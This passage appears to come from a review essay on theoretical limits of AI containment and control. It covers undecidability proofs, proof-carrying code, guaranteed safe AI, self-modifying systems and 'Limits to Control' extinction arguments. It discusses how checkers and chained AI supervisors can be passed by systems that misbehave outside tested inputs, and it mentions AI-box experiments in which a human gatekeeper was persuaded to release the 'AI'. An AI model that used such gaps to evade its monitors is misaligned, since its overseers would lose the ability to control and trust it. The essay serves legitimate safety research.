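If the checker allows Q, it opens the safe, the one forbidden act in Pérez-Acle's example, and otherwise Q does nothing. A checker that never allows a harmful program must therefore block Q, even though Q is then harmless. For each of four simple checkers, 64 to 409 characters long, Pérez-Acle built a Q by adding fewer than 950 characters to the checker.

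Every such checker blocks infinitely many harmless programs. If it blocked only finitely many, someone could add them to it as a list of exceptions, and it would be the perfect checker that can't exist.

Nobody would miss Q, so the price depends on whether the checker also blocks programs that people need. That varies with the rule. The cautious methods that certified nearly all of Pérez-Acle's very short programs under the rule against opening the safe reached a verdict on only 42.6% under a confidentiality rule, which requires a program to publish the same thing whichever secret it holds. (That figure leaves out programs whose true status was unknown.)

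Pérez-Acle also works out how much people can require a checker to allow. Suppose they list the programs it must allow, instead of demanding that it allow every harmless one. A checker that always answers can meet this requirement exactly when some decidable set contains all the programs on the list and no harmful ones. No such set exists if the list includes every harmless program. People can instead limit the list to programs that arrive with a valid, machine-checkable proof of harmlessness, which leaves the AI to do the hard work of finding the proofs. With a superintelligence, this limit could still exclude the most valuable plans, because their consequences might be the hardest to prove anything about.

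Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI able to audit any AGI would itself be an AGI and need its own auditor, so no finite chain of auditors ends in an unconditional guarantee of safety. This is a good objection to an auditor that has to judge whatever it receives, but it has less force against a gatekeeper that only checks proofs. Such a gatekeeper can be a short, fixed program that people verify once, however clever the AI that writes the proofs.

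A guard could also contain HaltHarm without predicting anything, by letting it run and blocking any call to HarmHumans(). Pérez-Acle notes that monitors like this fall outside the theorem because they change what a program does instead of classifying it. Blocking the harm is easy here because it is a single labelled instruction. If an AI did harm through a series of ordinary-looking emails, it would be less obvious what to block.

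Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people handle other incomputable problems with approximate methods, so in the best case we would face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. The cautious checker does better than this, because it errs only by blocking harmless programs. The theorem doesn't require us to accept even a small chance of letting harm through if we are willing to lose some harmless programs. If we do accept that chance, how useful a low error rate is again depends on which programs the AI produces.

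### Arbitrary programs and particular programs

Many press reports presented the paper as a proof that nobody can design a complex AI without unintended consequences. Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the mathematics but disputes what follows from it. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers want to know about the program in front of them. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable, and researchers have formally verified a whole operating system.

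The distinction is even sharper than CSER makes it, because a question can only be undecidable if it covers infinitely many cases. Whether one program does harm on one input is always decidable. The answer is either yes or no, so a correct algorithm for that case is either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no", even if nobody knows which.

Even a single program can supply infinitely many cases, because its input can vary. In the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, the program is always HaltHarm, and only its input changes. Similarly, a laptop has one operating system, but no algorithm can tell for every file whether opening it will eventually wipe the disk. So if a program runs whatever it is given, knowing which program it is isn't enough to decide whether it is safe for every input.

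CSER recognizes that the argument depends on this. It replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary. Both sides cite Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. Alfonseca and colleagues use it to support their assumption that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER answers that people could in principle carry out any program too, but they choose what to do for reasons, and hardly anyone would call them unpredictable in principle.

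The comparison with Pythagoras has a limit, because some particular statements have no proof from a given set of axioms. For example, a variant of Q could search without a time limit for a proof from those axioms that it is harmless, and open the safe if it finds one. If the axioms never yield a false proof of harmlessness, the search never succeeds, so the program is harmless but the axioms can't prove it. CSER says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, as Pérez-Acle's random programs also suggest, but a superintelligence could make that effort.

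Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected restricting the programs. They accept that formal verification works for highly restricted classes of programs, in applications such as train scheduling, but write that such restrictions "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence". They argue that machines meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change will need Turing-complete languages, powerful sensors and the state of the world as input.

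This argument treats a property of the language as a property of every program written in it, but people can write provably harmless programs in a Turing-complete language. Also, not every restriction makes a program less useful. A climate model that has to finish within a year is about as useful as one with no deadline, and what it will do in that year on given data is decidable. The point about inputs is better, and it would hold even if the halting problem had a solution. A proof about a machine that acts in hospitals and markets has to rely on a model of them, and that model may be wrong.

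Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard containment is with the busy beaver problem. A busy beaver is a Turing machine, a very simple abstract computer, that starts with a blank tape and leaves as many symbols on it as any machine with the same number of states can before halting. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers of every size. When they wrote, about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled them all with a computer-checked proof, and confirmed that the long-standing record holder, which halts after 47,176,870 steps, is the five-state busy beaver. As Alfonseca and colleagues explain, undecidability doesn't prevent people from solving the problem for any given size, but the methods have to become more complex without limit as the size grows, and a superintelligence would be far larger than a five-state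 machine.

CSER's reply also relies on people designing the AI they have to check. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who writes that "we would be toast" if people received a finished, highly intelligent machine and only then looked for a way to control it. Fox worries that AI is heading this way, because developers understand modern deep learning models so poorly that the machines might as well have come from outer space. Nobody can read a network's billions of numerical weights and tell how it will behave on all the inputs it will meet. Undecidability isn't the cause of this problem, because a trained network that produces a fixed number of words does a finite calculation, and anyone with a copy can predict the result by repeating it.

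### Traits that Rice's theorem does not cover

Fox disagrees with Alfonseca and colleagues mainly about Rice's theorem. They use it to argue that people may not even know when superintelligence has arrived, because "display superintelligence" is a non-trivial property, just like "harm humans". Fox replies that the theorem covers only some of the traits a machine can have.

Fox defines a *trait* as any set of machines. A trait is *semantic* if it depends only on which output a machine gives for each input, and *syntactic* otherwise. Rice's theorem covers every non-trivial semantic trait and no syntactic one. Speed is syntactic, because adding pointless steps to a program slows it down without changing its output.

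Fox suspects that intelligence depends partly on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, however good the answers were. Morality may depend on speed too. A self-driving school bus may have one second to choose between going off a cliff and two collisions, and a machine that deliberates too long in almost every such case isn't moral. If Fox is right, we can't use Rice's theorem to determine whether an algorithm could recognise intelligent or moral machines.

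Fox grants that Alfonseca and colleagues are correct about containment under their own definition. If a contained machine is one whose outputs never harm people, containment is semantic and so undecidable. Fox instead defines a contained machine as one that never leaks dangerous information, either in its output or in the way it computes that output. A machine that wrote a secret into its memory, erased it and then gave a harmless answer would fail, because someone watching the memory could read the secret. Another machine could give the same answers and pass, so containment in this sense is syntactic, and Fox concludes that its decidability remains open.

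Fox is right about the scope of Rice's theorem, and also proves that some syntactic traits are undecidable. A simple example is "harmless, with an even number of characters in its code". This trait is syntactic because it depends on the length of the code, but a test for it could also be used to test any program for harmlessness, since adding a space to a program of odd length makes the length even without changing what the program does.

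The impossibility result also holds for Fox's definition of containment, because the HaltHarm proof doesn't use Rice's theorem. Suppose a machine runs T on I and then publishes a secret. Unless running T is itself a leak, the machine is contained in Fox's sense exactly when T never halts on I. A test for this kind of containment would therefore solve the halting problem.

Requiring the machine to be fast doesn't make safety decidable if the machine must behave well on every input. In a slightly adapted version of Pérez-Acle's example, a program accepts a text of any length, runs T on I for as many steps as the text has characters, and does something forbidden if T has halted by then. The program always finishes promptly, but it behaves well on every text exactly when T never halts on I. So "fast, and harmless on every input" is undecidable even though it is syntactic. To make the property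 decidable, people have to limit the inputs, for example to a million listed texts, as well as the running time.

Fox thinks that containment may well turn out to be undecidable, partly because of five experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI in a box and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper over text chat to let him out. Yudkowsky succeeded three times. This is evidence that people are bad gatekeepers, but it has no bearing on what an algorithm can decide.

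### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Q has a curious feature. The checker can't certify that Q is harmless, but anyone who believes that the checker never allows a harmful program can see that it is. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, built a theorem on this kind of gap. They renamed two of its three main terms for the conference version, Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, and the newer names are easier to follow:

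- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain by answering "don't know".
- *Trust* is the assumption that the system is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The theorem is that an accurate and trusted system can't have human-level reasoning. One of the tasks they use is to determine whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it halts on every input. Let A be the AI system, and suppose for now that A always finishes and never answers at random. Panigrahy and Sharan define a program called Gödel_program, after the logician Kurt Gödel, which works as follows:

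1. It runs A on the text of Gödel_program itself.
2. If A answers "well-behaved", it loops forever.
3. If A gives any other answer, it halts.

Suppose that A is accurate. If A answered "well-behaved", the program would loop forever and the answer would be false, so A never gives that answer. The program therefore always reaches the third step and halts, so it is well-behaved. A person who trusts A can work this out and so solve a problem that A can't, because the proof assumes nothing about A's answers except that they are accurate.

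The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes never finish. In that version, Gödel_program receives a program P and a written record T. Without running A, it checks whether T is a genuine record of A working on P and concluding that P is well-behaved. If so, it runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns P's output with "Not" in front; otherwise it halts. When A is accurate, Gödel_program always finishes, because A approves only programs that halt. If there were a genuine record of A approving Gödel_program itself, then Gödel_program, given its own text and that record, would have to return something different from its own output. So no such record exists, and A can never approve Gödel_program.

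Developers could train a new system to handle this one case, but someone could then write a new Gödel_program about the new system. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding out whether one point in a network can be reached from another. Even in a finite network of size T, an accurate system has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps, although a person who trusts the system has a short proof that the point is unreachable.

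The human's advantage comes entirely from trusting A. Without assuming that A is accurate, a person can prove only that the program halts if A is accurate, and nothing prevents A from proving that too. People also have blind spots of this kind. If Alice asserts the sentence "Alice will never assert this sentence," it is false. If she is accurate, she will never assert it, so it is true. Other people who trust her can say that it is true, but Alice can't. By this standard, Alice also falls short of human-level reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people are superior to machines in general, and they distinguish their result from Roger Penrose and John Lucas's contested argument that Gödel's theorem shows no machine can match the human mind.

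They also prove a version for systems that are only *calibrated*. If such a system answers "halts" with some probability p above zero, the program's actual chance of halting must be within 0.25 of p, and the same goes for "does not halt". The new Gödel_program runs A on its own text again and again to estimate whether A answers "halts" more than half the time. If so, it loops forever, and if not, it halts. When p isn't exactly 0.5, the estimate is wrong at most 1% of the time. That leaves these cases:

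- If p is above 0.5, the program halts at most 1% of the time, so p is much too high.
- If p is exactly 0.5, the estimate rarely settles and the program halts at most 10% of the time, so p is again too high.
- If p is between 0 and 0.5, the program halts at least 99% of the time, so p is much too low.
- If p is 0, the program halts at least 99% of the time, and A never says that it halts.

Only the last case is compatible with calibration, so Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A always abstains. Strictly, their definition also allows A to answer "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time, but A fails to solve the problem either way.

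Panigrahy and Sharan require the system to be roughly right about every program, including one written to make its answer wrong. This is much stricter than calibration in the usual sense. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance, and she can still be badly wrong about a particular day. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem doesn't rule out an AI whose probabilities are reliable on average.

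The change of names matters because the old names could mislead readers about the theorem. In 2025 Panigrahy and Sharan called a system "safe" if it made no false claims and an "AGI" if it had human-level reasoning. Their result, that a safe, trusted system can't be an AGI, could therefore be misread as a proof that AGI will be dangerous if people trust it. By their definition, an AI that designed weapons for anyone who asked would be safe if everything it said was true, and an AI that got a single chess problem wrong would not be. Under Brcic and Yampolskiy's definition, in which a system is safe if the world stays in the states it wants, people lose no safety when an AI answers "don't know" about Gödel_program.

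Panigrahy and Sharan warned in 2025 that their definitions were strict and that more practical ones might avoid the result. In 2026 they restated the incompatibility in terms of accuracy and human-level reasoning, which makes clear that the theorem concerns what a system can correctly assert. The conference record still lists "Safety" among the paper's keywords.

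## Safety proved for systems designed to be checked

The theorems in the previous section apply to a checker or reasoner that must handle any possible program. Engineers have an easier task because they can choose to write a program that they know how to check. CSER made this point in general terms in reply to the containment theorem. Other researchers have since described how to build such systems, and one recent paper argues that the approach fails once an AI can modify itself.

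### Systems built from proved parts

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can tell for every AI whether it is aligned. They conclude that developers should build alignment into the architecture instead of adding it to an arbitrary AI afterwards. The journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), keeps the construction and covers AI agents in more detail.

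The construction starts from a judge, a function J(i, o) that returns TRUE if the output o is acceptable for the input i. A model is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. Developers then take three steps:

1. They choose a finite set of base models and prove that each is aligned.
2. They choose a finite set of operations for combining models, and prove that each operation turns aligned models into an aligned model.
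3. They build only what these operations can produce from the base models in finitely many steps.

This gives an infinite family of aligned models. The record of how the developers built a model is the proof that it is aligned, so nobody has to analyse the finished model.

A design can fail at the second step. If neither of two programs ever opens a safe, running one after the other won't open it either, so this property still holds when they are combined. But suppose the rule is that an output may exceed its input by at most 10. A program that adds 10 satisfies the rule, while running it twice in a row adds 20 and breaks it.

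Melo and colleagues work through only one property, halting, in detail. Each layer of a neural network performs a fixed number of simple calculations, so any finite stack of layers always halts. They say that halting makes a model's alignment decidable but doesn't make the model aligned. If inputs are L bits long, a checker can run the model on all 2^L of them and show each output to the judge. The fixed input length matters as much as the halting, because safety can be undecidable even for programs that always finish promptly if they accept texts of any length, as the previous section showed.

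Since 2^L runs are far too many in practice, Melo and colleagues propose a filter. The system runs the model, passes its output to the judge, and replaces any output the judge rejects with a fixed, approved one. This works for any model that halts, but it guarantees only that the judge approves every output that leaves the system. Whether the outputs do harm depends on the judge. If it approves each of a hundred emails that together amount to a fraud, the filter lets all hundred through. Melo and colleagues assume that the judge has already been supplied and call defining it the main practical difficulty.

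An agent calls a model repeatedly in a loop, so it may run forever even though every call finishes. They would therefore add a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit, but a million computers that each checked a billion steps a second would need about 38 years to get through that many.

The journal version also suggests giving the AI a utility function U = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that grows with running time until it exceeds any possible reward. This gives an AI that maximises U a reason to halt, which is weaker than the mathematical guarantee of eventual halting that the paper claims. The counter, by contrast, stops the AI whatever it is trying to do.

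### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Melo and colleagues present their result as support for a more ambitious plan, which Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) set out in *Provably safe systems*. Under this plan, people would run powerful AI only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a formal specification. Neural networks could still discover useful algorithms, but an AI would rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code with a proof attached, and computer chips would run only code that has such a proof.

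The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the formal language MetaMath that is only 300 lines long. An untrusted superintelligence could write both the code and the proof, as long as it did not help write the checker.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that AGI can be controlled only by building systems that are proved safe. Its main argument is that if there is no proof that a computer with finitely many states has some safety property, there must be a way to violate that property. This is right for an exactly described machine, because a search through all its states either finds a violation or amounts to a proof. But the search may take far too long to carry out, so failing to find a proof doesn't show that the machine has a flaw. The argument also doesn't cover the world outside the machine.

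An AI rewritten as checkable code may also lose some of its abilities. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect performance to fall, because a trained network is just one way of carrying out a calculation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) expresses more doubt, comparing the AI to a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but couldn't write down how they recognise their own mother.

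Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, turned the idea into a broader research programme. A guaranteed safe AI, in their sense, has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

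They want AI to follow the example of civil engineering. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

A machine that makes DNA to order shows how the components depend on each other. If the specification is "never make any of these thousand sequences", the verifier needs only the machine's design, and Dalrymple and colleagues count this among the easy early projects. But a customer could order a dangerous sequence in two halves and join them at home. A specification that prevents this could be "never make anything that someone could use to produce a pathogen". That is closer to what people want, but the world model must then include a good deal of biology and some account of what customers do.

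So the proof shows that the AI will keep to the specification if the world behaves as the model allows. In the terms used earlier, the specification defines the safe set, and the AI provably never takes the modelled world out of it.

**The world model.** Dalrymple and colleagues show how doubt about the world model weakens the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and the AI is provably safe for n steps relative to the model, then the AI is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

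Human behaviour is especially hard to predict, so they suggest that the model list everything a person might do and the verifier show that the AI is safe in every case. The longer the list, the fewer actions the AI can take. For example, a car that must be safe whatever any pedestrian does may hardly be able to move.

Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a proof about AGI could become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good reply, which is that current physics is accurate within known limits and the specification can require the AI to stay within those limits. But they admit that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

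They also consider the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. They answer that an AI has to predict the world reliably to carry out a dangerous plan, so if such an AI is possible, adequate models are too. This doesn't quite follow, because a verifier has to cover every route to disaster, while an attacker has to understand only the one it plans to take. A better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and if those assumptions are set out in an explicit model, regulators and the public can at least challenge them.

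Engineers routinely write specifications for many machines, such as a drone that must stay inside a region. Nobody knows how to write one for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on the circumstances of the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could specify something easier to measure than harm, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop doing so once a capable AI optimises for it. A proof would then show that the AI meets the specification, but its advice could still harm people.

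### What AI could verify by late 2026

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI could not yet verify code automatically on the scale they needed, but they hoped it soon could. Progress since then has been fast. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such proofs used to take experts years.

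The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. They cover libraries that Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tests by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs. The team turned these tests into formal specifications, according to OpenNET (2026), in the Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. An input of that size has more than 500 million bits, so it would be hopeless to try every input, as Melo and colleagues' exhaustive check did. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

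These results answer much of the complaint that proofs take too much work. They don't help with the world model, because a claim about memory errors concerns only a program and a processor. They also don't show how to prove anything about the behaviour of a large neural network.

As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes in the specification matter more. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for the company Runtime Verification, say in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing the specification and the model. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a file-compression program with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data returns exactly the original. This property is essential, but a program that left every file unchanged would also have it.

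Even short specifications can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about the proof checker Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also examines the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 290 came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Lean itself had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept a false proof.

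### When the system changes itself

Even if developers get the specification, the world model and the proof right, the proof covers only the program they checked, and an advanced AI might rewrite itself afterwards. The strongest reply to the whole approach, which Gumbau Mezquita published in June 2026, is based on this possibility.

The first part of the reply addresses Melo and colleagues. Gumbau Mezquita grants that people can in principle check one finite machine exhaustively, but argues that a changing AI could end up in any finite configuration, so a guarantee must cover them all. Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem seems to rule out such a guarantee. It establishes that no algorithm can determine, for every rule in first-order logic (the standard logical language), whether the rule holds in all finite structures. The proof turns a program T into a description that some finite structure fits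 if and only if T halts. The negation of that description therefore holds in all finite structures exactly when T runs forever.

Like Rice's theorem, this concerns every rule at once. Particular rules can still have simple proofs that cover finite structures of every size. Melo and colleagues use this sort of argument for their family of models, where one proof about the parts covers infinitely many systems.

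The second part is about self-modification itself. Gumbau Mezquita represents it as an update rule that takes a program's code and returns the code of its successor. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- What the successor does depends only on what the current program does, however someone has written the code.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and its successor is unsafe too.
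- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update will change its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. The first assumption makes this a property of a program's behaviour. It is also non-trivial, because the program with no output has it and the safe program with an unsafe successor lacks it.

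Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if people know a system is safe now, no algorithm can determine in general whether it will be safe after its next update. Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that nobody can permanently certify a general AI as safe, because the paper classifies any system that has stopped changing what it computes as narrow AI.

The first conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. In the paper's example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the update stops it from answering any input except 0. No updated program is safe, so anyone who knows that the program is safe before the update also knows that it won't be safe afterward. The only hard part is finding out whether the original program is safe.

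A different update rule does support the conclusion. Suppose the successor runs the current program's output as a program and opens the safe if that program halts. A program that only prints the text of another program, T, is harmless. Its successor is harmless only if T never halts, and no algorithm can determine that for every T. So Gumbau Mezquita is right that self-modification can make future safety undecidable even when present safety is certain.

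The second conclusion is much weaker. A system can keep changing and still have a simple proof of safety, as the first section showed with a program that counts upwards. The paper's use of "narrow" is also odd. A fixed program with a memory can learn new facts and skills, just as a computer can run new software without a new processor. Such an AI could do every job a person can and still count as narrow, because the function from everything it has read to its next action never changes. People are the standard example of general intelligence, and they can't rewrite their own brains at will.

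Such an AI is hard to verify even if its code never changes, because a proof would have to cover everything it might read and remember. But this problem concerns a single program, and the theorem about updates doesn't apply to it.

### Allowing only changes that come with a proof

An AI could also keep modifying itself under a restriction. It could propose any successor, but a fixed checker outside its reach would install one only if it came with a valid proof that it met the specification. If the first version is safe, every later version must be safe too. If the AI can't find a proof, the current version keeps running. The theorem's third assumption fails under this restriction, because a safe program never gets an unsafe successor.

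Gumbau Mezquita concedes much of this when discussing shielding, in which a simple monitor limits an AI to permitted actions. The equivalent for self-modification is to permit only certain kinds of change. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the paper's impossibility result may then fail, and that if so it "simply does not apply", although the AI loses some capacity to improve itself.

The paper accepts less of the case for proof-carrying code. It says that if the AI waits for a new check after each modification, no uncertified version ever acts, but the logical problem remains because nothing guarantees in general that the new check is correct. This seems mistaken, because the checker only has to determine whether a given proof is valid. As with the cautious checkers in the previous section, undecidability means that some harmless improvements are lost, which the paper itself mentions.

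This rule could greatly restrict AI development. Developers now improve AI mainly by training, which changes billions of numbers at once, and nobody can prove that even one version of a leading model is safe in any broad sense. A company that adopted the rule today couldn't install its first version or any update.

People will also sometimes want to change the specification, so Tegmark and Omohundro propose "meta-contracts", which are rules for changing the rules, such as a required vote. A proof can show that the vote took place, but not that the new specification is good. People also have to place some trust in the checker's axioms, because Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

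The theorem about updates also underlies Gumbau Mezquita's argument against chains of AIs that supervise one another. A supervisor weaker than the AI below it can examine only a limited set of inputs, and the AI could change its behaviour on an input outside that set. A supervisor strong enough to avoid this problem would be a general, self-modifying AI, so the theorem would apply to it too.

The first half of this argument assumes that a supervisor can only watch what a system does. But a supervisor that reads the code can sometimes determine what it does on every input. For example, a program containing only the instruction "return 0" always returns 0. The second half assumes that the supervisor modifies itself in ways that could make it unreliable, but a fixed proof checker doesn't modify itself. The chain can end at such a checker if it has no bug like Lean's and nobody has tampered with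 its hardware.

The argument is much stronger against supervisors that work without proofs, such as AIs that grade each other's answers. For any plan that tests finitely many inputs at each stage and passes every system that gets them all right, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a sequence of systems that pass at every stage but misbehave on inputs outside the test. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that testing alone can't give a strong guarantee.

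A proof that an AI is safe can stop applying even if the AI never changes, because the world around it changes, partly as a result of what the AI does. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should keep revising their world models and verify their behaviour against each revised version. These revisions could introduce new mistakes. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that errors in an agent's observations, memory or feedback can persist through updates, and that accurate predictions alone don't show that a model is safe to act on.

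Dalrymple and colleagues would put a time limit on the guarantee. The AI would run for a fixed period and then shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passed verification again. Meanwhile, monitors would check for signs that the world model was wrong. Since switching off the controller of a moving car could cause a crash, they would also require a trustworthy backup system that could bring the car safely to a stop.

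## Control as a feedback loop that must keep humans alive indefinitely

Under the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, a safety guarantee lasts for a fixed period, after which people must renew it. Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry argue that the renewals must eventually fail for AI that can maintain and reproduce itself without people. They say nothing can stop such machines from eventually making the Earth unlivable, even if the machines start out with the goal of protecting us. Ellen and Landry belong to a small group of researchers who call their field "Limits to Control". Horizon Omega announced a three-day *Limits to Control Workshop* for the group, to be held in June 2025 at the University of Louisville, with Yampolskiy among the participants.

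The group's definitions page, *Limits to Control*, uses three terms in unusual ways:

- *AI safety* means that the conditions AI causes stay within the range humans need to survive.
- *Long term* means for ever in theory, and hundreds of years in practice.
- *Fully autonomous AI* is any assembly of artificial parts that keeps learning from its environment and maintains itself without help from people or other living things.

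This definition of safety is very weak, since an AI that locked everyone in comfortable cells would satisfy it. If this much safety is impossible, so is any kind that requires more. But the requirement that safety last indefinitely is about as strong as a time requirement can be, and the definition of AI is narrow. Today's models don't qualify, however clever they are, because people run the power stations and build the chips. A fully automated economy would qualify even if none of its machines were clever. So even if the argument works, it doesn't rule out a safe superintelligence that relies on people for its hardware.

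The group borrows its definition of control from Brcic and Yampolskiy, but it treats the controller as part of the AI, so its argument doesn't depend on Yampolskiy's argument about a less intelligent controller. Even if people give the AI excellent values, it still has to notice and correct the harm it does by accident. A reader therefore can't dismiss the group's argument on the ground that alignment is solvable.

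### Five steps, and what each can miss

Ellen divides the control of such an AI into five steps and suggests limits on each. Suppose a fully automated chip industry starts releasing a new chemical into rivers.

1. *Detect.* Sensors have to pick up the chemical. They cover only some places, noise blurs their readings, and the AI loses detail when it compresses the data.
2. *Model.* The AI has to represent what the chemical does. Ellen suspects that the interactions between machinery, society and ecosystems are more complex than anything the machinery can hold. The AI also can't know what code it will learn from future inputs.
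3. *Simulate.* It has to work out where the effects lead before they get there. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting data soon become large ones.
4. *Compare.* It has to judge the predicted effects against the values it is supposed to protect. That means reducing countless effects to a few measures, and the values may conflict.
5. *Correct.* It has to act in time. There is always some delay, and a pump in one place can't clean an ocean.

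He argues that the losses multiply. If each of the five steps deals properly with 90% of harmful effects, all five together deal with 0.9⁵, or about 59%. But the loop repeats, and if every pass corrects 59% of the remaining harm, five passes leave only about 1% of the original harm. This calculation assumes that later passes may catch what earlier ones missed. If no sensor can detect the chemical at all, more passes won't help. Permanent blind spots therefore matter much more than ordinary errors, and Ellen doesn't estimate how many there are. He poses the limits at each step as questions for other researchers.

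He accepts that every method of control is incomplete. His central question is whether enough control is possible. The group's wording has moved in this direction too. An earlier version of its definitions page, *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, referred to dynamics that are "impossible to control", while the July 2025 version says "cannot be sufficiently controlled". The new wording is better because something can escape complete control without ever threatening anyone's life.

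### Uncontainable, or bound to kill everyone

Ellen makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, which he calls *uncontainability*, is that nobody can establish, by any method, a sound statistical guarantee that the chance of AI causing human extinction in the long term stays below some acceptable level. The second, *convergence*, is that this chance rises towards certainty.

Convergence is a far stronger claim than uncontainability. An old bridge whose plans are lost may stand for centuries, although no engineer would guarantee it. Ellen thinks uncontainability is enough reason never to build such an AI. That may be right, but it depends on the precautionary principle, which no theorem could establish because it is a view about how much risk people should accept.

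The group's argument for the second claim is called *substrate-needs convergence*, a substrate being the material that something is made of. Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, sets it out as a chain of premises, which in slightly simpler words are:

1. No system can completely sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its environment.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that it can't foresee.
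3. Some of these effects make parts of the AI act in ways that favour growth more than the AI intended.
4. Natural selection favours those parts over the parts that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Preserving the original goals against selection takes more control than any system can have.
6. Over time, the parts that best serve their own needs replace the rest.
7. The physical needs of silicon machines and of living things are incompatible.
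8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.

The conclusion is that the AI will eventually expand until it has destroyed all biological life, whatever values it started with.

No part of the AI has to want this. Suppose a network contains 1,000 factories that build copies of themselves. One learns by accident to order a few more spare parts than it needs, and its descendants multiply 1% faster per generation than the others. After about 700 generations, half of the factories descend from it. Petillo compares parts of an AI that spread this way to cancer cells. The immune system suppresses most cancer cells, but some resist it and kill the body they live in.

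In the same example, if the AI's inspectors find and replace 2% of the faster-growing factories in every generation, those factories' share shrinks instead of growing. Ellen's good answer is that inspection is itself a form of selection. It removes the variants that inspectors can detect and leaves the ones they can't, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. But for the argument to succeed, the fifth premise must establish that some variants would stay hidden until the damage is beyond repair, and machinery that is making a planet unlivable is hard to overlook.

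### What the theorems about regulators prove

The group and its sympathisers cite theorems from cybernetics and information theory to show that control has absolute limits. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has discussed the argument with the group at length, was to give a talk about such limits at the Louisville workshop. According to Horizon Omega, the talk's question was "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" The three theorems cited most often are informative, though less so than people often claim.

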